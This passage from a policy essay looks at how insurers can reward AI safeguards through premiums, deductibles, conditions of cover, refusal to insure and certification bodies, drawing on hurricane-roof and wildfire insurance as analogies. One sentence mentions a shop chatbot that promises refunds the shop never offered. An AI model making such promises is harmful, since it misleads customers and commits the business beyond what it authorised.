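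The insurance saving also seems to have been about right. The body that publishes Louisiana's benchmark rates calculated that a FORTIFIED roof justifies 7% to 24% off the premium, depending on distance from the coast. Owners who stayed with the same insurer reported saving an average of 17.3%, close to the benchmark of 17.1% for the zone just inland. Some owners saved more by leaving Citizens, Louisiana's last-resort insurer, whose high prices give owners a reason to fix their roofs. By law, Citizens must charge at least as much as the most expensive sizeable insurer in each parish.

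Florida's grants stop at $10,000, but Charles Nyce of Florida State University estimates that building a truly hurricane-resistant house costs $20,000 to $30,000 more than ordinary construction, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Needs Much More Wind Mitigation Efforts. Researchers Have Some Bold Ideas* (2026). Florida's programme expired in June 2009, though the state later revived it. A lapse does little harm to an owner who already has a new roof. But checking an AI system's decisions costs money every year, so a clinic that relied on a grant to pay a reviewer might stop checking when the grant ended.

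### Conditions, deductibles and refusal

An insurer that cannot vary its price can still reward safety by changing the coverage. In the running example, it could charge every firm $106,250 and require each to pay a deductible on any claim. The precaution prevents three claims per hundred firms each year, so with a $200,000 deductible it would save each firm an average of $6,000 a year. The deductible would have to reach $800,000 for those savings to cover the cost of the precaution.

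Deductibles work much better when losses are small and frequent. Suppose the careless firm instead has ten claims of $10,000 a year and the careful firm has seven. The expected losses are still $100,000 and $70,000, but with a deductible of $8,000 per claim, the careful firm now saves enough on deductibles to cover the cost of the precaution. A shop whose chatbot promises refunds the shop never offered is closer to this case than a clinic whose triage software misses a serious illness, which is closer to the earlier case of rare, large losses.

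An insurer that can observe the precaution could go further and waive the deductible for firms that take it. A firm facing a 10% chance of the $1 million claim would then expect to save $25,000 a year, provided it could have afforded the $250,000 deductible. Florida already lets home insurers reward wind protection with lower deductibles instead of lower premiums, according to the Florida Senate's *Residential property insurance; rate filings* (2025). A regulator that had banned a rating factor might reasonably object that the insurer was charging for it in another form.

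Insurers can also make a safeguard a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* proposes this for AI instead of exclusions. To get full cover, firms would need documented models, bias checks, adversarial tests and an incident response plan. The condition puts pressure on careless firms even if everyone pays the same premium. But most of these requirements are documents, and a clinic could meet them all even if nobody read the system's alerts.

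Refusing a customer is the bluntest signal an insurer can send. Rate compression makes refusal more attractive because insurers lose money on careless firms. Some California home insurers now sell in high-risk areas only to owners whose houses meet the strictest wildfire standard, according to HSToday's *California's Wildfire Insurance Discounts Vary Widely, New Research Shows*. Several of the state's largest insurers have promised to cover certified houses, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Landmark study shows rebuilding Los Angeles to wildfire safety standards* (2026). An owner who would ignore a $95 discount may well pay for better vents to leave the FAIR Plan, which offers more limited cover.

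Rules against refusal can also remove this signal, depending on how the state writes them. Until it repealed the rule, Louisiana barred insurers from cancelling or declining to renew a home policy that had been in force for three years. An owner who let the roof decay after that could not lose the policy, and if the state had also held down the price, the insurer would have had little leverage. California's newer requirement weakens the signal less. An insurer must expand in wildfire areas until its market share there is at least 85% of its statewide share, but it can still choose which houses to cover, so it can prefer the safer ones. A state that wanted insurers to keep covering clinics that use AI could likewise set a quota for clinics in general, without protecting any particular clinic.

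### Who should judge the safeguards

Most of these methods need someone to certify that a precaution is real. Public ratings can also reward safety without changing premiums, because buyers can choose the safer product. The usual model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund to crash-test cars. CSIS says IIHS ratings have influenced car design for decades. A similar body could rate AI triage systems, and clinics could use the ratings when choosing a system, even in a state that fixed every premium.

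Several lawmakers have instead preferred to have the state license private verifiers for AI developers to hire. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) reviews the proposals. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help companies in court without fully protecting them. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits failed this year.

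Weil objects that developers will look for the most lenient verifier, as banks looked for lenient credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Supporters reply that the state can withdraw a bad verifier's licence. Weil answers that this would take expertise, and that the reason for using private verifiers was that the state lacked it. Florida's inspections support Weil, since owners chose the inspectors and most corrections went against the owners.

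But who pays the fee may matter less than who issues the certificate. Owners in Louisiana also pay the evaluator who checks a FORTIFIED roof, usually $300 to $600, but the certificate comes from an institute whose supporters pay for storm damage and would lose money if it certified bad roofs. CSIS wants licensed verifiers whose findings insurers can use. Insurers could reduce the conflict of interest by choosing the verifier. Weil would accept that arrangement as part of a plan to make developers buy liability insurance.

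A body that insurers fund has its own conflict of interest, because insurers lose money only when harm leads to claims. Car crashes usually produce claims, so the IIHS has good reason to care about most of them. An insurers' institute would have less reason to test triage software for errors that patients never discover. It would also have little reason to worry about a disaster too large for any insurer to pay for. Weil accepts the point about disasters, and would keep public oversight of extreme risks and make insurers liable for false risk assessments.

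Neither model yet covers what most deployers control. The IIHS rates cars, not drivers, and the proposed verifiers would mostly assess developers. A rating of triage software would help a clinic choose a system but would not show whether the clinic supervised it. An evaluator would have to visit each clinic to check that, as FORTIFIED requires for each house. An evaluator who charges $300 to $600 and returns every five years costs $60 to $120 a year, which is close to the $108 limit for the small clinic in the running example. But five years is too long, since the clinic could replace both its software and the staff who check it in that time.
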